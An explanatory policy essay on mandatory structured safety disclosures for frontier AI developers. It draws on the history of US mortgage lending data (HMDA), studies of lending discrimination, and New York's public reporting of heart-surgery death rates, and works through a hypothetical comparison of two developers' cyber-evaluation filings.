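# Mandatory Structured Disclosures for Auditing Frontier AI Systems

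## What is a mandatory structured disclosure, and what would it add to a company's safety report?

A mandatory structured disclosure is a report, required by law, that gives defined facts in a standard form so that readers can compare companies and track changes over time. US mortgage lenders have filed data on their loans since the 1970s, factories have reported toxic chemical releases since the 1980s, and hospitals in New York and Pennsylvania have reported deaths after heart surgery since the 1990s. Researchers, journalists and regulators use these filings to check what the organizations do. Companies that build the most capable AI systems also publish safety information, but each largely decides what to include, and outsiders have trouble checking it. Mandatory filings might make this information more consistent and easier to check, depending on what the companies had to file and who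 read it.

### What AI developers publish about safety

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI at a given moment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if its performance on a broad set of standard tests is no more than a year behind the best. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, gives examples from eight companies, including Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains such models. Laws need a more precise boundary than "most capable", and each sets its own.

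A safety claim is a developer's statement that a model, safeguard or practice keeps a stated risk below a stated level. Developers make these claims mostly in safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework contains the company's own published rules on which risks it tests for, such as help with cyberattacks, and what it does when a model crosses a danger threshold. A system card describes the tests, results and safeguards for a particular model.

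Brundage and colleagues point out that public information of this kind rarely gives the precise conditions of a test and usually doesn't show whether the company softened or withheld negative findings. A reader can judge whether a system card is persuasive, but often has little to check it against.

### The same claim as a sentence and as a filing

Suppose two developers each release a model, and both system cards say that the model "does not reach our danger threshold" for cyberattacks. Suppose a law also requires both companies to file the facts behind that claim. The developers and numbers below are hypothetical.

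| Field | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Danger threshold | Succeeds in 10% of attempts | Succeeds in 10% of attempts |
| Test | Network intrusion task, version 2 | Network intrusion task, version 2 |
| Model tested | Early version, six weeks before release | Released version |
| Safeguards during the test | On | Off |
| Spending limit per attempt | $10 | $200 |
| Attempts | 20 | 200 |
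| Successes | 0 | 4 |

Developer B's result is much better evidence for the claim than Developer A's, even though B's model succeeded in 2 percent of attempts and A's never did. A model exactly at the threshold would still fail 20 times in a row about 12 percent of the time (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12, if the attempts are independent). A would have needed 29 straight failures to bring that figure under 5 percent. For B, the chance that a model at the threshold would succeed four times or fewer in 200 attempts is below 1 in 100,000. An outside reader can work this out only because the filing includes the denominator, the number of cases in which the event could have happened.

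The other rows make the comparison worse for A. Its test ran with safeguards on, so some of its 20 failures may be refusals, which are little evidence of what the model could do for someone who got around the safeguards. A also spent little on each attempt. Evaluators call the effort to draw out the most a model can do "elicitation", and weak elicitation tends to make a model look safer than it is.

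Outsiders can also challenge a filing. An evaluator with access to A's released model could run version 2 of the task under the filed settings. If the model succeeded in nine of 30 attempts, A would need to explain the result, since a model below the threshold would score that high no more than about once in 500 such tests. The dispute would then be about something specific, perhaps the six weeks of further training between the test and the release. The same evaluator would find it harder to dispute the bare sentence in the system card, because the company could reply that it used another test or another version of the model, or that it meant something else by "threshold".

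None of this would show that the intrusion task is a good measure of danger. An evaluator could accept every number in the table and still think the task was too easy. *The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act at Thirty-Five* (Fishbein and Essene, 2010) describes a similar limit in US mortgage data, which it compares to a thermometer because the data show outcomes without fully explaining how lenders arrived at them.

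### From a legal duty to a consequence

The American lawyer Louis Brandeis wrote the best-known line in favor of publicity in *Other People's Money*: "Sunlight is said to be the best of disinfectants." He was writing in 1913 about investment bankers, whose large commissions investors rarely saw. He wanted the law to make bankers state the commission in every advertisement for a stock or bond. He expected that investors would then refuse bad offers and commissions would fall to a fair level without an official setting them.

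Brandeis also described how such a law could fail. In his account, a similar British law largely missed its purpose, partly because companies filed the facts only with a public official and partly because investors could waive the requirement. As a result, the information did not reach the people who might have acted on it.

A disclosure law has to get through five steps before it affects a company:

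1. The law defines the fields. Had it left out the row for safeguards in the example above, A's and B's results would look comparable when they are not.
2. Companies file complete and accurate entries. The US Department of Labor for years reviewed only a small share of the financial reports that unions owed it, and its penalties were modest. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, say the result was a high rate of late and incomplete reports.
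3. An agency publishes the filings. Health inspectors check restaurants across the United States, but most localities keep the results in government files, where diners will not come across them.
4. Outsiders analyze the data. This takes people with the skill and a reason to bother, and Fung and colleagues warn that the conditions under which such groups form are often demanding.
5. Someone with power over the company acts. A regulator opens a case, a court hears a lawsuit, a buyer goes elsewhere or a newspaper runs the story. The US mortgage disclosure law sets no lending standards, and Fishbein and Essene describe how it worked in combination with other laws that did.

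A failure at any step can stop the process. Even perfect data have no effect if nobody analyzes them. But the process does not always have to finish to work. A company that expects a newspaper story may change its conduct before anyone writes one, which is roughly what Brandeis was counting on.

### Targeted transparency

Fung and colleagues named the modern version of this idea "targeted transparency", meaning laws that require the disclosure of specific facts, usually by companies, for a specific public purpose. These laws are narrower than freedom-of-information laws, which open up government in general, but broader than warning labels, which tell people what to do without giving them the facts. The American Prospect reported that, by the book's count, the US federal government adopted 133 targeted transparency policies between 1996 and 2005.

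The three authors studied 18 policies and say they went from skeptics to pragmatists. All the policies had five features: a stated purpose, named disclosers, a defined scope, a set format and channel for the information, and some means of enforcement. For a policy to work, users also had to change their behavior because of the information, and companies had to notice and respond in a way that served the law's purpose. The book distinguishes between changing behavior and achieving a policy's purpose. If shoppers read nutrition labels and switch to cookies with less sugar but more saturated fat, the labels have changed what they buy without reducing their risk of heart disease.

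According to Fung and colleagues, users act on information when it helps them get something they already want, fits the way they already make decisions, and is easy for them to understand. Los Angeles County's restaurant grades meet all three conditions. Since 1998, restaurants there have had to post a letter grade for hygiene in the window, where people see it as they decide where to eat. Early research found that revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C, and that hospital admissions for food-related illness dropped.

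The relevant user of AI test results is more likely to be an evaluator or a regulator's analyst than a member of the public. These users can handle technical detail, but they need it in a machine-readable format that is the same across developers. Even a frank report would serve them poorly if it were a long PDF with a new layout for every model.

Fung and colleagues also found that transparency systems were more likely to weaken over time than to improve. Those that improved had organized groups representing users, benefited at least some of the disclosers, and had content people could understand.

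### The objection that nobody reads disclosures

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, the American law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) collected several hundred disclosure statutes from three states and surveyed the research on whether such rules work. They concluded that the rules regularly fail and that failure is inherent in the method. For a rule to work, lawmakers have to pick the right facts, companies have to convey them properly, and people have to read, understand and use them, which rarely all happens at once.

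Home loans are a common example. A US agency carefully designed a simpler mortgage form, which did well in its tests. But *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) reports that borrowers receive at least 50 forms at a closing, and the new one was added to a stack that can easily exceed a hundred pages. *TMI?* (Bubb, 2015) recounts that even Judge Richard Posner signed his own home loan papers without reading them.

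This is a strong argument about consumers. Its typical case, as Bubb describes it, is an inexperienced person making an unfamiliar and complex decision, usually while dealing with a specialist. With structured filings, the reader can be a specialist too. Fung, Graham and colleagues (2005), in *From Food to Finance*, note that brokers, analysts and fund managers use company accounts to advise clients and choose investments, so the accounts can help investors who never read them. The legal scholar Eric Orts, in The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure*, adds that financial filings support private lawsuits and government enforcement when a company lies. Evaluators, journalists and regulators could use AI companies' filings in similar ways.

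Ben-Shahar and Schneider rejected this reply. They argue that expert intermediaries already get the information without a mandate, and often rely on their own product tests and user feedback anyway. Ben-Shahar later called intermediaries "largely substitutes for, not complements to, mandated disclosure". That seems right for many consumer goods, since a magazine reviewing a toaster can buy one and test it.

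It is less convincing when only the company has the facts, or when outsiders can gather them only with great effort. Before the mortgage law, community groups searched property records to show that banks were avoiding their neighborhoods. Fishbein and Essene report that the records differed from county to county and the searches were laborious and hard to replicate, which left the findings open to attack.

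Outsiders can test a released frontier AI model themselves, so a filing about it mainly gives them a result to compare with their own. But they cannot test a model that a developer uses only internally, or count the test runs that the developer left out of its system card. Some evaluators get deeper access, but Brundage and colleagues say that this typically happens through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence what the evaluators examine and publish.

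Two of the skeptics' other objections remain valid even if experts read the disclosures. Much of the cost of collecting and reporting data is fixed, so the burden is greater for small companies, which matters for where an AI law sets its threshold. Lawmakers who have passed a disclosure rule may also consider the problem solved and put off harder measures that would do more. Still, Ben-Shahar and Schneider do not claim that every disclosure fails, and they accept that the Los Angeles restaurant grades seem to have worked. Bubb proposes testing which disclosures work, which is more useful than a general verdict for or against them.

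### Disclosure, evaluation and audit

In a disclosure, a company reports facts, and no one checks them as part of the process. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" to mean measuring or analyzing the properties of AI systems or of the organizations that operate them. They define an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines a company's records, technology and claims, to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the company meets a standard.

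In the earlier example, Developer A discloses that it made 20 attempts. An outsider who runs the intrusion task on A's model is evaluating it. An auditor would ask for A's logs, and might find that A made 60 attempts and reported only the 20 that looked best.

Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone cannot justify trust in frontier developers, because many of the important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want third-party auditors to have deep access to non-public information. This is a good argument against relying on public filings alone, but not against requiring them. Auditors need definite statements to check, and evaluators without inside access can use the same statements. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a similar "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish information to clear standards and independent parties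 check the safety claims.

Mortgage lending, hospital care and industrial emissions are the most useful precedents. The law has required standard filings in all three for decades, and Fung and colleagues could draw on quantitative studies of the results. They also involve three kinds of fact that an AI filing would probably contain: decisions a company made, outcomes that depend partly on how hard the cases were, and quantities the company estimated itself.

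## How did mortgage records let outsiders find lending discrimination?

In the early 1970s, residents of older neighborhoods in American cities complained that banks took their deposits but would not lend to them. They called this redlining, after 1930s maps on which a federal agency had used red to mark the areas it considered riskiest, many of them Black. Congress responded in 1975 with the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA), which required lenders to report where they made home loans. According to Fishbein and Essene, the chairman of the board supervising savings and loan associations had told Congress that his agency already had the power to demand such data, but "we have not required it." The Senate passed the bill 47 to 45, and only with a clause ending the law after five years.

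### From paper totals to individual applications

Community groups had wanted the 1975 law to cover the race and income of applicants. Congress dropped both before passage, and it took 14 years to put them back. The main changes to the data since then are these:

| Change | What became available | What outsiders could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 law | Paper totals of loans by neighborhood, at each lender's branch | Map one lender's loans |
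| 1980 amendments | Federal compilation of all filers in each metropolitan area | Compare lenders |
| 1989 amendments, public data from 1991 | One record per application, with race, sex, income and outcome | Calculate denial rates by group for each lender |
| Machine-readable filing, general by 1994 | Files a computer could read | Run national studies and link other data |
| 2002 rule, first applied to 2004 loans | Prices of the more expensive loans | Look for gaps in price |
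| 2015 rule, first applied to 2018 data | Credit scores, debt ratios, software recommendations and other fields | Test lenders' explanations, as far as the public version allows |

The first filings were hard to get because each lender kept a paper report at a branch and could charge for copies. The report gave loan totals for each census tract, an area of a few thousand people. Local groups compared these totals with census figures and almost always found fewer loans in poor and minority tracts. Federal banking agencies did not accept this as proof of redlining. The reports left out applications that lenders had turned down, so the studies could not show what share of applications lenders approved, and a tract with few loans might have had few applicants.

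The totals were still useful. The Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 required regulators to consider a bank's local lending record before approving a merger or a new branch, and community groups used HMDA totals to challenge these applications. Regulators denied few of them, but the figures gave the groups a basis for negotiating with lenders, and later filings let the groups check whether a lender had kept its promises.

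In 1988 the Atlanta Journal-Constitution published "The Color of Money", a series by Bill Dedman. The newspaper compared white and Black neighborhoods with similar incomes and found that, among middle-income neighborhoods, lenders made loans at five times the rate in the white ones. Matching by income dealt with the most obvious objection, that the white areas were richer, but the data still covered neighborhoods rather than individual applicants. For Dedman's follow-up in January 1989, the newspaper used a freedom-of-information request to obtain applicants' rejection rates, which the savings and loan regulator had been collecting for its own use. Savings and loans had rejected Black applicants about twice as often as white ones, and in some cities the ratio was as high as ten to one.

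Fishbein and Essene say the follow-up helped convince HMDA's supporters in Congress that it was time to seek more disclosure. The 1989 amendments required lenders to report the race, sex and income of applicants, and the Federal Reserve, which wrote the HMDA rules at the time, had lenders report each application separately. When its staff analyzed the first year of records in 1991, they found that lenders had rejected minority applicants two to three times as often as others with similar incomes. Many newspapers used the records to run the same calculation for named banks.

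Enforcement increased quickly. In 1992 the Justice Department sued Decatur Federal, a savings and loan association in Georgia, in its first case accusing a deposit-taking lender of a pattern of mortgage discrimination. The department had had the power to bring such cases for 24 years. It brought twelve more over the next five years, and Fishbein and Essene link this increase to the newly public records. Until 1992, bank examiners had also reviewed rejected minority applicants' files in isolation, checking whether each denial had a credit-based reason. They then began comparing those files with white applicants' files, which could show that a lender had excused a flaw in one group but not in the other.

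By the late 1990s, many critics worried more about lenders overcharging minority borrowers than about lenders refusing them. HMDA had no price field, so researchers had to use a government list of lenders that specialized in expensive loans to guess which loans were expensive. The 2002 rule made lenders report how far a loan's annual rate exceeded the yield on a comparable US Treasury security, if the difference was at least three percentage points (five for second mortgages). When the Federal Reserve first screened lenders using the new field, it flagged 260 with statistically significant racial gaps. By 2009, bank regulators had referred more than 100 lenders to the Justice Department as a result of this kind of analysis.

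### The lenders' objection and the Boston study

Lenders reasonably replied that the 1991 figures did not prove discrimination. HMDA recorded an applicant's income but not credit history, existing debts or the size of the loan relative to the value of the home. Lenders consider all of these, and if minority applicants were weaker on them, a lender that ignored race would still reject them more often. Without those fields, nobody could use HMDA data to tell whether this explained the higher rejection rates.

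Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston asked local lenders which facts about finances, employment and property those lenders used in their decisions, according to a Boston Fed retrospective (2020). The economists then collected those facts on every Black and Hispanic applicant from 1990 and on a random sample of 3,300 white applicants. The additional data included credit histories, debt burdens and loan-to-value ratios (the loan divided by the value of the home).

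The lenders were partly right. *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (Munnell, Browne and colleagues, first released in 1992) found that minority applicants had, on average, weaker credit histories, more debt and higher loan-to-value ratios. In the raw figures, lenders denied minority applicants 2.7 times as often as white applicants. Holding the extra facts constant reduced the ratio to roughly 1.6.

Boston lenders denied 11 percent of white applicants. Munnell and colleagues estimated that the lenders would have denied 17 percent of minority applicants with the same finances, jobs and properties as those white applicants, a gap of six percentage points. Dividing 17 by 11 gives about 1.55, and rounding in the two rates probably accounts for the difference from the adjusted ratio of 1.6.

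The Boston Fed's retrospective gives a different gap, just over eight percentage points, because its comparison starts from the minority applicants, who had weaker characteristics on average. Lenders denied 28 percent of them and would have denied 20 percent of white applicants with the same characteristics. The same disadvantage produces a bigger percentage-point gap here because more of these applicants were close to the line between approval and denial. The odds of denial (denials divided by approvals) are less sensitive to this, and were about 1.7 times as high for minority applicants in the first comparison and 1.6 times as high in the second.

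Munnell and colleagues also suggested that the gap arose because loan officers overlooked flaws more often for white applicants. Lenders approved 97 percent of minority applicants with unblemished credentials, but most applicants of every race had some flaw, and loan officers had a lot of discretion over which flaws to overlook.

The study drew heavy criticism. Three follow-up papers questioned its data and its statistical methods. Economists at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, then went through the objections with the Boston data. Glennon and Stengel (1994), in *An Evaluation of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston's Study*, looked at three kinds of problem:

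- **The statistical model.** Several alternatives fitted the data better than the Boston Fed's. Race still had a large and highly significant effect in them.
- **Errors in the data.** Correcting the obvious mistakes changed the results only slightly.
- **Differences between the groups.** They let the model weigh each financial fact differently for white and minority applicants. About half of the difference in denial rates then came from the characteristics of borrowers and neighborhoods, and about half from different treatment by race.

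They called their conclusion a "qualified confirmation" because they could not resolve every question about the model with the Boston data. That seems about right to me for a single city in a single year, but the conclusion depended on a special survey by a central bank. An ordinary researcher could not have asked 131 lenders for their loan files.

### Which of the new fields the public may see

After the 2008 housing crisis, Congress expanded HMDA and moved responsibility for it to a new agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The bureau's 2015 rule required lenders to routinely report much of the data that the Boston survey had collected. From 2018, they had to report each applicant's credit score, debt-to-income ratio and combined loan-to-value ratio. They also had to report the result from any automated underwriting system, software that scores an application and recommends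 a decision. Lenders that make few loans are exempt from reporting the new fields.

With these additions, the records revealed far more about individual borrowers. HMDA data contain no names, but American property records are generally public and often show who took out a mortgage and when. A neighbor with an exact date or address could match the two sets of records and learn the borrower's income or credit score.

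The CFPB's *Disclosure of Loan-Level HMDA Data* (2018) explains that the bureau read the law as requiring a balancing test. Under this test, the bureau must modify a field if releasing it unchanged would create a risk to applicants' privacy that the public benefit does not justify, given HMDA's purposes. It must consider fields in combination as well as individually, since a field that is harmless alone can help identify someone when combined with another.

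The bureau withheld some fields and made others less precise:

| Treatment | Fields |
|---|---|
| Withheld | Credit score; result of the underwriting software; property address; application and decision dates; loan and loan officer identifiers; free-text entries, including written-in denial reasons |
| Blurred | Loan amount and property value, to the midpoint of a $10,000 interval; age, to ranges; debt-to-income ratio, to ranges below 36 percent and from 50 percent up |
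| Exact | Debt-to-income ratios from 36 to just under 50 percent |

The bureau left debt-to-income ratios exact between 36 and 50 percent, where analysts most need precision because lenders set their limits at different points in that range. It found no similar compromise for credit scores. Government economists can still use the bureau's full records, so in practice HMDA has two levels of access, which AI filings might also need.

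### The disparity with and without the confidential fields

The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom, used the public version of the data to look for racial disparities in lending. In *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data*, Martinez (2021) started with more than 17 million records for 2019. He kept about 2.4 million applications for ordinary home purchase loans without government insurance that ended in a loan or a denial. He held 17 variables constant, including income, loan amount and the two newly public debt measures, to isolate the association between race and denial.

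Compared with similar white applicants, the odds of denial were 1.8 times as high for Black applicants, 1.7 times as high for Native American applicants, 1.5 times as high for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants and 1.4 times as high for Latino applicants. The article says denial was that many times "as likely", which slightly overstates the differences. If a lender denies 8 percent of white applicants, odds 1.8 times as high mean that it denies about 13.5 percent of similar Black applicants, which is 1.7 times the rate for white applicants.

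Because the records identify lenders and places, Martinez could also say where the gaps were widest. He found large disparities in 89 metropolitan areas and at seven lenders, three of them tied to the country's largest homebuilders.

The Mortgage Bankers Association (MBA) objected that the analysis lacked credit scores and credit histories. Lenders had said that Martinez's previous investigation, in 2018, was missing three facts. He now had two of them but still lacked credit scores, which lenders already filed but the CFPB removed from the public data. The Markup's *Investigating Racial Bias in Mortgage-Approval Algorithms* (2021) acknowledged that scores were missing and asked the bureau to publish them in ranges, as it did with other sensitive fields.

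Three economists in the Federal Reserve System could use the unredacted file. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, studied nearly nine million applications from 2018 and 2019. They estimated the gap between Black and white denial rates several times, adding controls as they went:

| Held constant | Black-white gap in denial rates |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.1 percentage points |
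| Recommendation of the underwriting software | 4.3 points |
| The same, plus credit score, debt ratios, income, loan amount, lender, place and month | 2.0 points |

So the full file accounts for more than three-quarters of the raw gap, while the fields available before 2018 explain little of it. Bhutta and colleagues mention two other recent studies that lacked credit scores and estimated gaps of 7 to 10 points.

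Some of the difference from The Markup's result comes from the choice of loans. Bhutta and colleagues included refinancing and government-insured mortgages, and left out applications that had not gone through the main underwriting systems. The steps in the table avoid this problem because they all use essentially the same applications. They don't perfectly isolate the effect of the confidential fields, since the last step adds public facts, such as income, along with the credit score. Even so, they make it hard to treat an estimate from public data as a measure of discrimination by lenders.

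Even the last two points may be too high. The software is not allowed to consider race or neighborhood, but it recommended approval less often for Black applicants than for white applicants who looked identical in the HMDA fields. It must have been using facts that HMDA leaves out, such as cash reserves. Bhutta and colleagues also compared the 100 largest lenders and found that those strictest with white applicants tended to have the largest unexplained gaps for minority applicants, while the least strict had gaps close to zero. One would expect this pattern if strict lenders applied tougher standards on the missing facts to everyone.

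Bhutta and colleagues set out to measure only one kind of discrimination, in which a lender treats two people with the same risk factors differently because of race. Their analysis holds the software's recommendation constant, so it takes the software's rules as given. If a rule gives weight to something that is common among Black applicants but does little to predict whether they will repay, the analysis counts the resulting denials as explained. The Markup was interested in that possibility but couldn't test it either, because the software's results were among the withheld fields.

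Racial disparities can also arise before the lender decides. Lenders often gave "incomplete application" or unverified information as the reason for the unexplained denials. In a separate survey, Black borrowers were much more likely than similar white borrowers to report delays that forced them to redo paperwork. Bhutta and colleagues take this as a sign of worse service, which records of final decisions would mostly not show.

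Munnell and colleagues, using similarly detailed controls, found a gap of about eight percentage points in Boston in 1990, compared with two or less nationally in 2018 and 2019. Bhutta and colleagues attribute the change to better compliance with the law. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the earlier figure covers only one city.

Public data did prove useful for deciding where to look. In October 2021, federal officials cited Martinez's findings when announcing a new effort against mortgage discrimination, according to The Markup's *Markup Investigation Cited by Officials in Announcing New Mortgage Discrimination Enforcement* (2021). The officials could open the confidential files and ask lenders for more information. Bank regulators have long used HMDA data this way, to screen for lenders that deserve closer examination.

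### What lawsuits changed

If HMDA works mainly by guiding enforcers, its value depends on what enforcement achieves. *Enforcing Fair Lending*, a Federal Reserve working paper by Maury, Suher and Zhang (2026), compiles 39 lawsuits over mortgage discrimination. The federal government brought 28, cities brought seven, and private plaintiffs brought four as class actions. Nearly half alleged discriminatory prices. Most of the others alleged redlining or "reverse redlining", in which a lender targets minority neighborhoods with bad loans.

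The study linked the lawsuits to HMDA records from 1991 to 2023 and made three comparisons at once: Black applicants with white applicants, the four years before a lawsuit with the four years after, and the sued bank with other banks in the same city. This design is meant to remove the effects of changes that affected every lender, such as a housing crash, and changes at the sued bank that affected all of its applicants.

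At banks that nobody sued, Black applicants had a denial rate nine percentage points higher than white applicants with the same income and loan size. At sued banks, the gap was about 12 points before the lawsuit and narrowed by 3.9 points afterwards, to about eight. The share of Black applicants who got a loan rose by 3.2 points relative to white applicants. Competitors in the same city seem to have reacted too, narrowing their gap by about one point, though the evidence is statistically weak.

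Maury and colleagues report a serious weakness in their main result. Some of the sued banks were also under orders from bank regulators to fix problems at around the same time. When Maury and colleagues left those banks out, the gap in denial rates no longer narrowed. It grew by 0.8 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Lawsuits may work best alongside regulators' orders, or the orders may have gone to the banks with the most room to improve. There were too few lawsuits to distinguish between these explanations.

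Some of the later improvement may have happened even without a lawsuit, if plaintiffs tend to sue after an unusually bad year. Relative to competitors, the gap at sued banks was two points narrower two years before the filing and four points wider one year before. The study also used no credit scores, but this matters less than it did for The Markup because a stable difference in scores between the groups would not affect a before-and-after comparison.

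None of these figures measures the effect of disclosure, because the sued banks and their competitors all filed HMDA data before and after each lawsuit. The evidence on disclosure itself is weaker. Lending to minority borrowers rose in the years after the 1991 release, and HMDA's supporters often credit the data. But regulators also toughened enforcement in the same period, and Fishbein and Essene acknowledge that researchers have struggled to separate HMDA's effect from those of other laws and changes in the market.

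The first Trump administration is a rough test of the opposite case, in which filing continues but enforcement stops. Maury and colleagues cite a working paper by Ballew and Pears (2023), who found that federal fair lending actions fell by 99 percent after the administration changed in 2017. Banks then charged Black and Hispanic borrowers higher interest rate spreads, especially at banks that had faced enforcement before. Other things also changed in 2017, but the result suggests that public records alone were not enough to restrain those banks.

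### The federal retreat

The second Trump administration went further in April 2025, when the president ordered federal agencies to give low priority to "disparate impact" cases. These cases challenge a policy that harms one racial group without adequate justification, whether or not the company intended the harm. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed removing disparate impact liability from its rules on equal credit. HMDA data reveals unequal outcomes much better than it reveals intent, so a regulator that pursues only intentional discrimination has less use for what outsiders find in it.

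The bureau also proposed to shrink a newer disclosure rule before lenders had to comply with it. HMDA's supporters had originally wanted the 1975 law to cover small-business loans. Congress required that reporting in 2010, and the CFPB issued a rule in 2023. Its November 2025 proposal would exempt lenders that make fewer than 1,000 such loans a year, up from 100. It would also cut several fields, including the loan's price, the reasons for a denial and the business's number of employees. Researchers could still see which businesses applied and which ones lenders turned down, but not what successful applicants paid or why the others were denied. They would have roughly the information that mortgage researchers had in 1991.

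## What happened when hospitals had to publish death rates and prices?

Mortgage records mostly describe lenders' decisions, but a hospital's death rate also depends on how sick its patients were when they arrived, so a fair comparison between hospitals has to adjust for that. New York State has been trying to do this since 1989, when its health department began recording every coronary artery bypass operation, in which a surgeon routes blood around a blocked heart artery.

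Each record identifies the hospital and surgeon and shows whether the patient died in the hospital. It also covers roughly 40 conditions the patient may have had beforehand, such as diabetes, kidney failure or an earlier heart attack (Cutler, Huckman and Landrum, *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, 2004). Pennsylvania soon had a similar program. Until 1994, no other state's mandatory public reports used clinical facts beyond those in the standard summary of a hospital stay, according to *Is More Information Better* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003).

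### How a newspaper got the surgeons' results

In December 1990 the department published each hospital's death rate for 1989, but it held back individual surgeons' results. Newsday, a New York newspaper, sued for them under the state's freedom-of-information law. *M.D.'s Describe Concerns About Public Release of Outcome Statistics* (Chassin, Hannan and DeBuono, 1996) gives the department's reasons for resisting: surgeons did too few operations in a year to have stable death rates, and officials expected readers to misinterpret the numbers.

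This was a reasonable worry, because chance alone could make the same surgeon look excellent one year and dangerous the next. If a surgeon does 50 bypasses a year and each patient has a 2.5 percent risk of dying, no patients would die in about 28 percent of years. In about 13 percent of years, at least three would die, for a death rate of 6 percent or more.

The department lost the case, and Newsday published the surgeons' results in December 1991. Doctors reacted angrily. The program's advisory committee of specialists voted overwhelmingly to recommend that hospitals submit data that couldn't be traced to individual surgeons, which would also have stopped the department from studying individual surgeons. In 1992 the department and the doctors compromised. The department would combine three years of results and name only surgeons who had done at least 200 operations at one hospital in that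 time.

If the risk of death is again 2.5 percent, about a quarter of average surgeons would, by chance, have a death rate of 1 percent or less or 4 percent or more, even with 200 operations each. *To Publish or Not* (Mason and Street, 2004) reports that some New York surgeons lost their jobs after the state published death rates for 88 surgeons. A later analysis suggested that nearly half of the 88 had moved from one half of the ranking to the other.

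The first newspaper stories ranked hospitals that differed by a few tenths of a percentage point, differences too small to matter statistically or medically. From 1992 the department worked hard to explain the figures to journalists, and Chassin and colleagues say later stories focused on how hospitals were using the data to improve.

In 1992 England's National Health Service included hospital death rates, adjusted for patients' age, sex and diagnosis, in a set of official statistics. One hospital had almost twice as many deaths in general surgery as expected. Mason and Street say that the rates received virtually no publicity, and that even the minister responsible for health didn't know they existed.

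### How the state allows for sicker patients

New York's method is called risk adjustment. The department fits a statistical model to all the bypass operations in the state to estimate how much each recorded condition adds to the risk of death. It uses the model to calculate every patient's probability of dying, and the average of these probabilities across a hospital's patients is the hospital's expected death rate. *Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care*, which used surgeons' results from the five states that published them in 2015, gives the formula for the last step:

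adjusted rate = (observed rate / expected rate) × statewide rate

The ratio in the brackets does the real work. A ratio above 1 means that more patients died than the model predicted, and multiplying by the statewide rate turns the ratio back into a percentage. Here is a hypothetical hospital, first with its original records and then with more conditions recorded for the same patients:

| | Original records | More conditions recorded |
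|---|---|---|
| Operations | 200 | 200 |
| Deaths | 6 | 6 |
| Observed rate | 3% | 3% |
| Expected rate | 2% | 3% |
| Statewide rate | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Adjusted rate | (3 / 2) × 2.5 = 3.75% | (3 / 3) × 2.5 = 2.5% |

The hospital has gone from 50 percent worse than the state as a whole to exactly average without saving any more patients, much as an AI developer might improve a test result by changing how it runs the test. The change may be honest. If the hospital's doctors used to leave lung disease off the form and then started including it, the second column is more accurate. An outsider who sees only the adjusted rate can't tell whether it improved because of honest corrections, exaggeration or better surgery.

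A hospital that exaggerates its patients' risk also makes other hospitals look worse. When the state fits its model to a year's operations, the expected deaths across all hospitals add up to the actual deaths. If one hospital's expected deaths rise because it exaggerated, the total for the other hospitals must fall.

The adjustment also depends on having the right fields. In 2001 the British society of heart surgeons objected to new English rankings that used routine hospital records. It named old age, emergency surgery, poor heart function and a previous heart operation as the four most important risk factors in a bypass, but the rankings accounted for only the first two. The society said that a patient whose heart attack had left him very breathless could be ten times as likely to die as the average patient, and some hospitals treated many more such patients than others. American lenders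 made the same complaint about the missing credit scores.

Some errors are easier to prevent. Mason and Street list a case in which missing patient ages defaulted to 115, which improved the adjusted results. A filing system that rejected implausible ages would have caught the error.

### Did publication save lives?

The most famous result from New York is a 41 percent fall in adjusted mortality in three years. Hannan and colleagues (1994), in *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State*, used the records of all 57,187 patients who had a bypass without other heart surgery at the state's 30 bypass hospitals from 1989 to 1992:

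| | 1989 | 1992 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual death rate | 3.52% | 2.78% | −21% |
| Adjusted death rate | 4.17% | 2.45% | −41% |

The actual death rate fell only half as much. The rest of the drop comes from a rise in the expected rate, which can be calculated by rearranging the formula. If the study used one statewide rate as the baseline for all the years, the expected rate rose by about a third, from 0.84 times that baseline (3.52 / 4.17) to 1.13 times (2.78 / 2.45), meaning that New York's bypass patients were recorded as much sicker than three years earlier.

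Hannan and colleagues took this increase as real. Hospitals may have started operating on more difficult cases, but they also had a new reason to record every risk factor. The critics Green and Wintfeld argued that coding changes were making the results look better than they were. Mason and Street cite their work for an example of misrepresentation, in which hospitals miscoded how common certain conditions were and so reduced their adjusted death rates.

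The state checked for this by comparing hospitals' patient lists with its separate database of hospital stays to make sure no one was missing. Independent auditors also compared a sample of filings with the patients' medical records. Chassin and colleagues report that expected death rates calculated from the audited data did not differ significantly from those calculated from the hospitals' own submissions.

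These audits are good evidence against widespread invention, but they aren't conclusive. The department conducted one in 1989 and the next in 1992, so it had no annual check while hospitals were first adjusting to publication. The audits also can't detect a change in the medical records themselves. If doctors begin testing for more conditions and recording milder cases, the expected rate will rise even though the filing still matches the record.

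Actual deaths did fall, though, and no change in coding could have caused that. To find out whether publication was responsible, researchers compared New York with places that had no public reporting, and got different answers:

- Researchers at Duke University used records from Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older Americans. According to California Healthline's *Cardiac Care*, they found that deaths after bypass surgery fell by 33 percent among New York's Medicare patients and by 19 percent nationwide.
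- Ghali and colleagues (1997), in *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery*, compared New York with Massachusetts, which had no statewide reporting of outcomes. Cutler and colleagues note that the decline in New York from 1990 to 1992 was not significantly different from the decline in Massachusetts.

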